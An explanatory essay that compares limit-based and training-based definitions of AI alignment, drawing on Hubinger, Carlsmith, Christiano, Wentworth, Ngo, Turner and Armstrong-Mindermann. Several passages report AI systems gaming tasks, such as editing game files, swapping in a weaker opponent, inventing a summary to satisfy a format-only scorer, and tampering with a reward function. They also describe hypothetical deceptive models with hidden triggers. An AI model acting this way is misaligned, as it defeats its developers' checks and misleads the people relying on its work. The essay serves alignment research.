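# Should AI alignment be defined for arbitrarily capable systems or for actual training procedures?

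## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or at least in ways people would not judge harmful. Researchers also call a single system, such as a chatbot or a game-playing program, aligned if it behaves acceptably. "Behaves" can refer only to what the system does with its current abilities, or also to what it would do with far greater ones. A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other, and much of the writing on alignment uses both senses without distinguishing them.

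Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from advanced AI, gave an example in a 2020 comment on definitions proposed by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A robot optimises for beating you at chess. If it is weak, it only looks for good chess moves, and nobody could object to it. A stronger robot with the same objective might figure out how to drug your tea to win.

Whether the weak robot is aligned depends on whether the claim is about the robot as it stands or about any more powerful robot with its objective. It is aligned on the first reading, since moving pieces well harms nobody, but on the second it is already misaligned, even while it only moves chess pieces. Carlsmith asked Hubinger which he meant, and Hubinger settled on wording about an agent that makes no mistakes in pursuing its objective, which is much closer to the second reading.

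Language models already do a milder version of this. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) describes experiments in which models played tic-tac-toe against a program with access to perfect play, which no honest player can beat. The most common trick was to edit the file that stored the board, for instance to put the model one move from winning. Some models tried to replace the opponent's algorithm with a weaker one. They could tamper with the game because they had access to the files, which a player who can only name squares does not have. So a system can be "more powerful" because it has access to more things, without being cleverer.

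### Rewards, training and optimal policies

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into actions. The chess robot's policy takes in the position on the board and outputs a move. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but most modern policies are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. Training is the automatic process that adjusts those numbers to improve a score. The score is called a reward if higher is better, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and a loss if lower is better, such as the error the network makes when it predicts the next move in recorded games.

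Training often comes in stages. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) consider a large network that developers first pretrain to predict a huge body of data and then fine-tune, or train further for a narrower purpose. The fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned reward. A second model, trained to imitate human judgements, provides the reward. A chess robot could be trained the same way, first on a million recorded games and then in live games against people.

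Capability is, roughly, how much a system can get done when its abilities are directed at a task. The robot might become more capable by searching more deeply, learning some pharmacology, or getting an arm long enough to reach the cup. "A more capable version of the robot" could mean any of these quite different changes.

An optimal policy is one that scores as high as possible on a given objective. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π collects. Then π* is optimal if J(π*) ≥ J(π) for every policy π available to the robot. Which policy is optimal depends on which policies are available. If the robot can only make legal moves, π* plays the best possible chess against you. Suppose it also has an arm and a bottle of sedative, and that the best honest play beats you in 90 per cent of games, while drugging you first wins 99 per cent. With a reward of 1 per win, J is 0.90 for honest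 play and 0.99 for drugging, so no optimal policy plays honestly, even though the reward function is the same. An optimal policy is therefore defined relative to an objective, a set of actions and an environment, and an actual robot may never come close to it.

### What "the same objective" can mean

Carlsmith's two robots share an objective, but "objective" could mean more than one thing for a trained robot. The usual distinctions come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

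The base objective is the reward or loss that training optimises, which for the robot is a reward of 1 for a win. The behavioural objective is the goal that the robot appears to pursue, as inferred from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that take behaviour and infer a reward that would explain it. The definition is less exact than it sounds, because when the robot blunders, a perfect method would have to decide whether it made a mistake or was trying to lose its queen, and the definition doesn't include a rule for deciding. They also concede that on a loose enough reading even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to act like a bottle cap.

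Training may produce a network that itself searches through possible moves or plans and picks those that score well by a criterion represented inside the network. That criterion is the mesa-objective (*mesa* is the paper's counterpart to *meta*, for "below"), and only models that search in this way have one. Training produces it without anyone writing it down, because a network that used it did well.

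*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe, which helps distinguish the inferred goal from the internal one. One program searches for its best move, assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible, and the other looks up its moves in a giant table. They can play identically, so an observer would ascribe the same behavioural objective to both, but only the searching program would have a mesa-objective, if training had produced it. If the rules change, the searching program can work out new moves, while the table is useless. The difference also matters for the chess robot, because a search can run for longer or over a wider range of actions, whereas it is hard to say what a more powerful table would be.

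These objectives can lead to the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for either. Similarly, if the chess robot has only ever moved pieces, its behavior so far is equally consistent with "win within the rules" and "win".

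Outer alignment means that fully optimising the base objective would be acceptable to people. Inner alignment means that a trained model's own objective matches the base objective it was trained on.

Ngo and colleagues recount an outer failure in which people rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a claw, and the policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it looked like a grasp. For failures in new situations, they distinguish capability misgeneralisation, where the policy becomes incompetent, from goal misgeneralisation, where it competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. (A policy that avoids the former has capability robustness.) Their reason for separating the two can be illustrated with a policy that has two learned parts, one that predicts what will happen after each action and one that rates the predicted outcomes.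 A better predictor normally makes for fewer errors, but if the rating part is wrong, it makes matters worse, because the policy plans more effectively towards the wrong outcome. Learning what sedatives do to people would improve the chess robot's predictions without correcting how it rates outcomes.

Good conduct during training also does not reveal which goal lies behind it. *Here's two different ways an AI can turn out unfriendly* describes two systems that both seem, in training, to be trying to make people happy. One has a concept of happiness that matches ours while the system is weak but differs from ours in edge cases once it is strong. The other behaves helpfully because of a balance of unrelated goals, and it pursues those goals instead when it becomes more capable.

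### Limit definitions and retraining definitions

There are two ways to make a claim about the stronger robot more exact. A limit definition refers to perfect training, unlimited computation or arbitrary capability. Under this definition, the objective "win at chess" is unacceptable if the policy that maximises it would drug people, however harmless the present robot is. A retraining definition refers to what the system would do after a specified further training procedure, such as another million games with the same algorithm and reward. The verdict can then depend on the procedure, because training might reinforce tampering with tea if the games take place in real kitchens, but not if they take place on a simulated board.

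When a developer has already done the further training, anyone can check the answer to a retraining question. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often language models take actions that score well but that their developers or users did not intend. In one task, a model found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the scoring script, saw that the script checked only the format, and made up a summary. The study included four pairs of models in which the later model was made by training the earlier one further with reinforcement learning. In all four pairs, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. The increase from DeepSeek's V3 to its retrained successor, R1, was 56 per cent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues add that the earlier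 models sometimes could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat, so some of the difference came from their lack of ability, as with the weak chess robot.

Which definition is useful depends on the job. Someone who has to judge a training objective before any model exists has no behaviour to look at, but a limit definition lets them look for flaws by reasoning alone. For example, if the highest-scoring policy drugs the opponent, the reward is flawed. Alex Turner disputes the value of this exercise in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, arguing that a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and need not be safe for a smart agent to optimise directly. A reward for winning at chess might produce a robot that is devoted to sound play and never considers drugging its opponent. This is a fair objection to treating the limit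 test as a requirement, but the test is still useful because a reward that gives tampering a high score will reinforce it whenever the policy happens to try it during training.

Retraining definitions are better suited to predicting future systems. A company that plans to train next year's robot with the same procedure and ten times as many games wants to know what that procedure will produce. It may learn very little from the best score theoretically possible. It can instead run smaller versions of the procedure and extrapolate, though the extrapolation may be wrong.

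Certifying a model for release is different again, because it concerns one fixed network and the situations that network will meet. A limit definition would count the weak chess robot as misaligned, which doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether it is safe in the living room. Retraining still matters if customers can fine-tune the model. But even for the fixed network, Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that a powerful AI has to reject catastrophic options, and nobody can safely test that by offering it real ones. The certifier therefore has to infer behaviour in untested conditions from behaviour in tested ones.

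Attaching a capability level to every claim might avoid these problems, so that the robot is "aligned at club strength" and no more. *ALBA*, a blog post on building aligned systems in stages of increasing power, leans toward this approach, arguing that "aligned" makes no sense apart from capacity. Its example is a reward that fits human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few odd ones that people thought to consider. Stating a level makes the label more accurate, but the owner of an improving robot still has to find out the level at which its alignment stops holding.

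### Existence, discovery and relevance

People arguing about the drugged tea tend to conflate three issues: whether the idealised question has an answer, whether anyone could find the answer, and whether it matters for systems people will build.

Given a reward, a finite list of actions and a full description of the environment, a game of limited length mathematically must have an optimal policy, or several that tie. A more powerful version of this particular robot is much less well defined. If the robot searches by a criterion that only rates board positions, "the same objective" implies nothing about tea until somebody decides how to extend the criterion to kitchens. One engineer could strengthen the robot by letting it search more moves ahead, another by retraining it with the arm attached, and the results might have little in common. Perhaps one of them has a better claim to be *the*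 stronger version, but that needs an argument.

An answer can also exist but be out of reach. Chess, for example, has an optimal policy that nobody has computed. Similarly, once the procedure is fixed down to the random numbers, there may be a definite answer to what the robot would do after a trillion games in real kitchens, but the experiment would be too expensive to run, and dangerous if the worry is correct. This difficulty is not evidence that there is no answer, and indirect evidence could still come from theorems, the network's internals, or moderately capable robots. But if no fact exists, more experiments will not produce one, and the sensible response is to ask a more specific question.

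Whether a fact about the limit is relevant is a separate question. Suppose everyone agreed that the unlimited robot drugs the tea. A shop that sells the robot locked at its present strength could ignore this, but a laboratory that plans to strengthen it every year could not. The laboratory would most need to know the strength at which tampering begins, and it could not learn that from a fact about the limit. Carlsmith himself came to doubt that the limit was the right target. In his earlier notes, titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he rejects as the wrong standard an AI whose values people would be happy to see optimised arbitrarily hard. In his later essay of the same name, he does not require "safety at all scales", meaning the ability to go on safely to the most powerful agents possible. He would settle for safe access to the main benefits of AI systems that are vastly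 better than people at nearly every cognitive task, and would then get those systems to help with anything stronger.

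## Defining alignment by perfect training or unlimited computation

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, once proposed to settle what "aligned" means by reference to what a system would do with infinite computing power. He was arguing with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, in the comments under his own post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. (Corrigibility, as Dai used the word there, is roughly the property of being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control.)

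Christiano called an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants and, above all, is not trying to take the user's resources or power. An aligned AI may still make mistakes, even catastrophic ones. Dai tested this definition with "mindcrime", the mistreatment of conscious minds that an AI might simulate while thinking. If an AI commits mindcrime because it has not worked out that its user would object, Christiano did not count this as a failure of alignment, since people make moral errors of this kind too. He did count an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone, since it hides the plot because it knows its user does not want this.

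Dai found it unclear where to draw the line between an AI that is trying to do what the user wants and one that is not. An AI might aim to do "whatever the user wants" but be wrong about what that is, or it might aim at the particular things the user does in fact want. Christiano meant the first. Dai replied with the example of an AI that infers the user's wishes through a hand-written procedure. If the procedure misses one wish, the AI is presumably still trying. If it concludes that users want nothing but paperclips, hardly anyone would say the AI is still trying. Errors vary in kind and severity, and Christiano had no rule for deciding which ones mean that an AI is no longer trying.

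So Dai suggested calling an AI X per cent aligned if, in the limit of infinite computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically feasible in the universe. The limit is attractive because it removes mistakes that come from too little thinking. Christiano himself gave the example of an AI with infinite computation that could consider every possible theory of physics, and so would be much less likely to destroy the world in a badly judged experiment. Progress in physics would then no longer be part of the alignment problem, and he agreed that it shouldn't be.

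He objected that the formula leaves out too much else. It covers what an agent does with infinite computation, but not what happens when somebody runs the agent on a real computer. He and Dai had been discussing difficulties caused by an AI's imperfect models of people, which would be irrelevant under the formula but seemed to him extremely important in practice.

Dai fairly replied that Christiano's own definition ignored the same difficulties, since under it an AI that commits mindcrime through ignorance doesn't count as misaligned. Christiano restated the contrast between failing to notice and plotting, and admitted that he expected a long discussion about the difference. Dai has the stronger argument on consistency, but Christiano's objection still holds for systems whose faults would disappear with more computing power. Suppose an AI uses a trained network to approximate some exact calculation,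 and the network has come to pursue an aim of its own. With infinite computation, the AI could do the calculation exactly and would never use the network. Under Dai's formula the AI would count as aligned, even though the system that people actually run is plotting.

Christiano proposed calling a system that meets a limit definition "asymptotically aligned" and using "aligned" as short for "actually aligned, as implemented in the real world". He thought even the asymptotic notion was hard to define. He tried defining it as a property of a system that, given infinite computing power and perfect information about its operator, makes the decisions that are optimal by the operator's preferences, where "preferences" is a placeholder for a concept that nobody has yet worked out. Including perfect information is sensible because a machine cannot find out what a particular person wants by computation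 alone. Dai was happy to ignore practical limits at first and coin terms such as "feasibly aligned" later. Christiano agreed that a definition for the limit might be a useful step, but did not see how to get from there to the finite case.

### Hubinger's definitions

Evan Hubinger's 2020 definitions address that last problem. Most of them describe an agent that pursues its goal perfectly, and a separate condition is meant to account for the difference between that agent and the real one.

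| Term | Definition | Idealisation |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no action that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or otherwise problematic | None |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned | Optimal policy |
| Outer alignment | Any model that scores optimally on the objective, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned | Perfect training and infinite data, plus the optimal policy inside "intent aligned" |
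| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with the base objective | Optimal policy |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective, even in situations unlike training | None |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a searching model's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective | Optimal policy |

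"Impact aligned with the base objective" presumably means doing nothing that is bad by the base objective's standard, whereas plain impact alignment uses people's judgement. Hubinger explains that he uses "optimal policy" mainly to talk about an agent that never makes mistakes. He adds that, more rigorously, one can imagine recovering the agent's apparent goal with perfect inverse reinforcement learning on infinite data, then taking the best policy for that goal. Every mention of a behavioural objective therefore relies on a second limit.

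He connects the terms by three implications:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment ∧ objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment

When the goal a searching model appears to have matches the goal it searches by, the two goals have the same optimal policy, so inner alignment is sufficient for objective robustness. It is not necessary, because a model that does not search can be objective-robust in another way.

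Outer alignment and objective robustness do not guarantee intent alignment, although the arrow suggests they do. The reasoning behind the arrow is that the base objective measures what people care about, and the model's apparent goal agrees with the base objective. But outer alignment concerns only models that score optimally, and objective robustness doesn't require full agreement. It requires only that the best policy for the model's apparent goal does nothing bad as measured by the base objective. Suppose the highest possible score is 100, every policy that scores 100 is harmless, and one policy that scores 99.9 poisons a reservoir. The objective is outer aligned. If the 99.9 policy best serves a model's apparent goal, the model still looks nearly perfect by that objective, but it is not intent aligned.

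There is a similar gap between intent alignment and impact alignment, because an agent can perform well but not optimally, and a single mistake can be disastrous. A later review of the definitions describes an AI researcher who means well but is unwittingly building a dangerous AI. His apparent goal is fine, and the reviewer could not say in what sense he lacks capability robustness. If the answer is that he performs terribly by his own goal because he would hate the result, then "performs well" has to mean "makes no catastrophic mistake", and it becomes true by definition that intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment. The reviewer also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which say roughly that no learner does better than any other when averaged over all possible environments. An agent can therefore do well in unfamiliar situations only if those situations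 are restricted in some way, and Hubinger did not specify a restriction.

### Which mistakes, and which data

Hubinger first defined an agent as intent aligned if its behavioural objective is "aligned with humans". Carlsmith asked about the chess robot because this definition left open how powerfully the robot was supposed to pursue its objective. Hubinger then borrowed his definition of outer alignment, but another reader noticed that the two definitions were circular, so Hubinger switched to optimal policies. The new wording specifies that the imagined agent pursues its goal perfectly, but not what opportunities for action it has. Carlsmith's stronger reading covered any opportunities as well as any degree of power, but under the new wording the chess robot still passes if it can only move pieces and may fail if it has an arm.

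Richard Ngo objected to the use of "infinite data" in defining outer alignment. A model receives a finite number of inputs during its existence, and a giant table that stores the right answer to each of them has perfect loss. Intuitively, such a table is not intent aligned. If so, every objective has an optimal model that is not intent aligned, and no objective can be outer aligned.

The obvious fix is to require the best answer to every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger declined this because it was stronger than he needed and, since it relies on a counterfactual, harder to define. He required only the best answer to every input the model is actually given, in training or afterwards. This deals with part of the worry. If the objective rates answers well, a lookup table with perfect loss gives a good answer whenever anyone consults it, so it does no harm. It is less clear whether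 the table is *intent* aligned, because a finite list of good answers fits any number of apparent goals. A definition restricted to inputs that occur also no longer covers what the model would have done in other circumstances, which is a large part of why people talk about limits.

In a separate discussion, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the related argument that if people use a model in situations that differ from those in training, more training data of the same kind won't help, even an infinite amount. Hubinger replied that his infinite data includes situations from both training and use. Wentworth answered that the proportions then matter, because the best strategy may differ depending on whether a quarter of the data comes from training or 98 per cent. Hubinger thought this was true of reinforcement learning but not of supervised learning, where a model learns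 from labelled examples, because perfect loss there requires the right answer on every example, however rare.

Wentworth's counterexample was a system that predicts from an MRI scan whether the patient has cancer. A scan does not contain enough information to be certain, so infinite data will include the same image both with and without cancer. The best single answer for that image can depend on how much of the data comes from training and how much from later use, which "optimal given infinite data" does not specify. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data and 70 per cent do at the hospital that uses the system. If a quarter of the infinite data comes from training, the overall rate is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 70 = 60 per cent, and the best answer is "cancer". If 98 per cent comes from training, the rate is about 31 per cent and the best answer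 is "no cancer".

Hubinger said he wanted his definition to exclude problems of generalisation, but Wentworth thought it did so only when there were none to begin with. Hubinger had a better reply for reinforcement learning, which was to use the policy that is optimal in the environment where the model is actually deployed. This does fix the mixture, but whether a reward function is outer aligned then depends on where people use the model. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that outer alignment is about the objective alone.

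Hubinger had a reason to include more than the training data. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, described a reward that gives +100 for stepping on lava, in a small simulated world where the training levels contain no lava. The reward is faultless if judged by training alone, and so is a policy that will walk into lava whenever it can. Shah agreed that this would be a bad result. But showing that an objective is outer aligned in Hubinger's sense requires arguing about every situation that might come up. Shah preferred to put that burden on inner alignment, so that people could check outer alignment by watching behaviour in training.

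Ngo also asked how the real world, which keeps changing, could be the kind of environment that has optimal policies. Such environments are usually modeled as Markov decision processes, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Hubinger did not think change was a problem, because the description of the state can be expanded to include whatever causes it. But he conceded that the original reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and wrote that outer alignment then "starts breaking down as a concept". For instance, the chess robot's reward may not specify whether beating an unconscious opponent counts as a win.

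The reviewer who came up with the example of the well-meaning AI researcher also found "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" obscure. Hubinger's explanation about an agent that never makes mistakes does not help, because it assumes a rule for telling mistakes from intentions, and no such rule has been given.

Shah doubted that the two kinds of robustness can be cleanly separated. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between failures of capability and failures of objective. For example, a medical chatbot that gives wrong doses for a rare condition may not have learned the right dose, or its objective may be to give answers that sound plausible. If further training makes such errors gradually rarer, there may be no point at which one explanation replaces the other. The distinction is still useful as a warning that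 more skill will make things worse in extreme cases, such as an agent that runs skilfully to the wrong door. The blurred boundary is a bigger problem for a chain of logical implications than for a warning.

### Judging the objective or the whole training process

Wentworth's own version of outer alignment begins with a formula that he took from Hubinger:

π* = argmax over π of E[Σₜ rₜ | π]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over the situations that may arise, and π* is the policy with the highest average total reward. The objective is outer aligned if π* is aligned with what people want. Wentworth takes the average over the training distribution. Hubinger said he had meant all data, including data the model receives after release. So Wentworth's definition applies to a whole training process, including its environment and data, while Hubinger's is meant to apply to the reward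 function in the abstract.

Wentworth concludes from his reading that, given outer alignment, every inner failure comes from imperfect optimisation. Suppose training produces a policy with a malicious component that performs search. If that policy is optimal in training, the process rewards misaligned behaviour as highly as anything else, which is an outer failure. If it isn't optimal, a perfect optimiser would not have chosen it. His model of a true inner failure comes from evolution. Some gene variants bias which of a parent's genes get into the offspring. In effect, they exploit a weakness in evolution's search, and they can spread even while they make the organism somewhat less fit.

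For example, suppose a company trains an assistant on ten million conversations and rewards honest answers. The assistant lies when a certain rare phrase comes up but is otherwise honest.

Suppose first that the phrase never occurs in training, so the liar scores exactly as well as an honest model. By Wentworth's definition this is an outer failure, because a policy that is optimal in training is misaligned. Hubinger classifies it as an inner failure, or as a failure of objective robustness if the model does not search. His definition uses the limit of infinite data, which includes the conversations after release. The reward would give the lie a low score wherever it occurred, so the liar is not optimal in that limit and the reward is sound. He says a deceptive model never survives infinite data, since it has to misbehave on some data point.

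If the phrase instead occurs in ten of the ten million training conversations, and the lying model loses reward in each, that model is no longer optimal in training, and only an imperfect optimiser would have kept it. Wentworth would now call the failure inner, even though the model and its lies after release are the same. Hubinger would classify the failure as he did before.

One commenter offered a counterexample to Hubinger's claim about deception. A model might return the correct output for every input while the running computation breaks into the computer that hosts it. Hubinger replied that one can count such effects as part of the output. The claim then holds, but "loss" has to cover everything the machine does.

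Ngo thought that Wentworth's definition made nearly every problem an outer alignment problem, because no training environment matches the real world exactly and in almost all plausible threat scenarios the AI gains access to capabilities it lacked in training. Wentworth partly agreed. He thought the training procedure should produce a system that copes with the changes people care about, and he did not think this was impossible. He was also willing to split his version of outer alignment into the question of whether the reward would favour good policies in deployment and the question of whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

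In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo avoids the limit by sorting failures according to their causes. The model isn't trained during testing, so the score that the reward function would give its test behaviour cannot have caused that behaviour. The behaviour comes from the rewards the model did receive and from the training method's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A failure is outer if wrong training rewards are its main cause, and inner if inductive biases are. The lying assistant never received a wrong reward, so on this account its failure is inner in both variants, as Hubinger said, and we can see this without imagining infinite data. Many real failures will have mixed causes, and classifying them will depend heavily on how we judge which cause is the main one.

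### Whether training seeks the optimum

All of these definitions except Ngo's refer to the policy that scores highest. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the assumption that trained agents tend towards that policy. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and those mostly concern rubbish and bins. Even if the robot later learns that the button exists, Turner sees no reason why it would start acting to get the button pressed, since it has no history of doing so.

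There are theorems according to which reinforcement learning finds an optimal policy, and Turner discusses one method that has such a guarantee, value iteration. It keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each state s is and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The bracket adds the immediate reward for action a to the estimated value of the states s′ that may follow, weighted by their probability P and reduced by a factor γ for delay. High values spread backwards from a rewarding state to the states that lead to it. If cocaine on the other side of the world gives a huge reward, its high value eventually spreads to the agent's current state, and the agent goes to get the cocaine. An agent that has to learn by trial gets the same guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every state. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would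 soon kill itself, and that a person can avoid addiction by never taking the drug.

He also rejects the argument that because training selects for reward, it must produce reward optimisers. As in the maze with red doors, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the goal. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people generally do not try to maximise it.

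*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* applies this directly to Hubinger's limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent's next experiences depend on its current policy, which depends on its past experiences. For example, someone who likes sweets and has sworn never to see a dentist will never collect data from dental visits, however long they live. "Infinite data" might mean that the agent explores every action in every state, but Turner does not know what that would mean in a world where many actions can't be undone and the agent can't observe much of its surroundings.

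Turner also argues that, taken literally, outer alignment is impossible for any reward that a physical device computes. An agent with enough options can alter the device, and the altered output can be higher than any honest score. Penalties for tampering don't prevent this. Suppose honest work yields 1 per step, while tampering takes ten steps, with a penalty of 100 in each, after which the altered device yields 10 per step. Over T steps, honest work yields T and tampering yields 10T − 1,100, so tampering yields more once T exceeds 122. If every physical reward fails the limit test, the test cannot help a developer choose between them. Turner imagines an opponent objecting that some objectives are still harder to game than others, and replies that such degrees of safety disappear in the limit.

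This seems right about physical devices, but Hubinger was defining a property of a mathematical function from states to numbers, which nobody can physically tamper with. The problem returns when someone implements the function in a machine and trains with it. Turner records a more practical reply from Christiano, that the reward can be inexact as long as it tracks what people want across the states the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two diverge.

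Christiano disputed the broader claim about training. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score better than a policy of trying to complete the task. The two policies behave differently wherever the reward is imperfect, and gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little at a time, favours whatever scores better. He agreed that gradient descent won't find the true optimum, but he did not see why it should miss this improvement, given that language models learned the meanings of words when they could have stopped at statistical associations. Turner replied that a higher score is a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't explain how training produces it. An agent could even avoid the experiences that would change its goals. If past training has made it fond of raspberries, and it foresees that a richly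 rewarded blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead, it can stay away from the part of the maze where the blueberry is.

A commenter objected that an agent able to foresee the effect of training on itself would also foresee the larger reward, and would go for the blueberry. Whether it would depends on the algorithm. Some systems plan ahead with a model of the environment and choose actions by predicted reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that reward is the target for a broad range of such algorithms. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards without such a model. This narrows his claim considerably, but it still applies to much of how developers train language models.

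Turner now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent learns about reward late, after forming other goals. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. He still expects such agents not to arise spontaneously, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic led a Claude model step by step towards tampering with its own reward function, which the model did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against the model strongly seeking the reward signal itself. It has little bearing on the more common behaviour of finding unintended ways to score well on a task, which Turner says his essay was never about.

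Hubinger responded that researchers already knew most of this. His 2019 paper had stated plainly that nobody knows how to make an agent that optimises a specified reward. He has nonetheless given up part of the framework. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" was to assume that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it. He later told Turner privately that a developer who rewards an agent for collecting gold coins wants an agent that cares about gold coins. Nobody intends the agent to maximise the rewards, so it need not matter that someone could fool the person who hands them out with a faked video of a coin. Hubinger expected that in practice developers would still need enough varied rewards to rule out an agent that likes silver coins just as much.

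Turner takes all this as good news, since people no longer have to find a reward that is safe to maximise. One reader's review of his essay draws the opposite conclusion, that developers have even less control over what they get if the loss function shapes a network without determining its goals. Ngo agrees with Turner that the extreme optima of a reward function matter less than people have thought, because they won't come up in training. But he considers it an overcorrection to treat only the inner problem as real, since better rewards are one of the few tools developers have for steering what a network learns.

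Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, keeps the plan of finding a good reward and getting an AI to pursue it, but drops the assumption of unlimited optimisation. In a comment under *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, he counts a reward as outer aligned if outcomes would be good enough if the actual AI maximised it to the best of its abilities, with the opportunities it really has. He reasons that the AIs in question will be limited in intelligence, so the reward need not withstand arbitrary optimisation. A reward device that the AI cannot reach could pass this test, whereas every device fails under Turner's argument. The result applies only to one AI in one use, so the developer has to repeat the work for its successor. The test is also still hypothetical, because the AI may in fact pursue something else, and somebody then has to judge what it could achieve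 if it maximised the reward as well as it could.

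## Is there a fact about what a more capable version of an agent would do?

Hubinger's definitions rely on the policy that would best serve the goal a system appears to have. Finding that policy requires dividing the system's behaviour into a goal, which stays the same, and a competence, which increases. If the chess robot keeps losing its queen, this division determines whether a more capable version would protect the queen or lose it sooner. Hubinger left the division to "perfect inverse reinforcement learning". But if behaviour is the only evidence, there may be no rule for dividing it, and "a more capable version of this robot" could then refer to several quite different machines.

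### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized the division. They were concerned with people, because an AI meant to serve people has to infer what they want from what they do, and people make systematic mistakes. But the model applies to any agent. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner p takes a reward function and outputs a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. A more capable version of the agent would keep R and replace p with a better planner, ideally one that outputs an optimal policy for any reward function.

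Far too many planner-reward pairs are compatible with the agent's policy. For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, namely the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. The robot's games are therefore compatible with a desire to win, to lose or to collect bishops. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. They also cite a theorem about someone who tries to serve the agent without knowing its reward. Whatever this helper does, there is some reward compatible with the observations by which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

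A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates an object. By this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

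- (p_π, 0): the agent wants nothing, and its planner outputs π regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for whatever action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is −1 for whatever action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other, and an anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

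A program that applies p to R produces π for any compatible pair, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Given π, each absurd pair takes only a few more lines of code.

For the chess robot, these pairs all predict the same current moves as the sensible pair, in which the robot wants to win and looks three moves ahead, but they imply different behavior for a more capable robot. If the robot wants to win, a better planner wins more games. If it wants nothing, every policy is optimal and a perfect planner could do anything. If it wants to do exactly what it already does, it is already perfect and will not change. In the anti-greedy case, the competent version would avoid every move the present robot makes.

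A fourth rival pair is no more complicated than the sensible one. It reverses the sign of the reward, and its planner reverses the sign back before using the reward. The policy is the same, but the robot now wants to lose and is systematically wrong about how to do so. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine which of the two opposite goals the robot has.

The theorem covers only programming languages in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. This restriction is needed because complexity depends on the language, and someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has the code "0". Adding running time to the complexity measure still doesn't make it favor the sensible pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that it would allow mixtures of them.

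They also conjecture that for people the sensible pair is *more* complicated than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. This part of the argument is weak for a hand-written chess program, since "search three moves ahead for checkmate" is a short description. But "want nothing, and do whatever a three-move search for checkmate would do" is hardly any longer, so the two would still be about equally simple.

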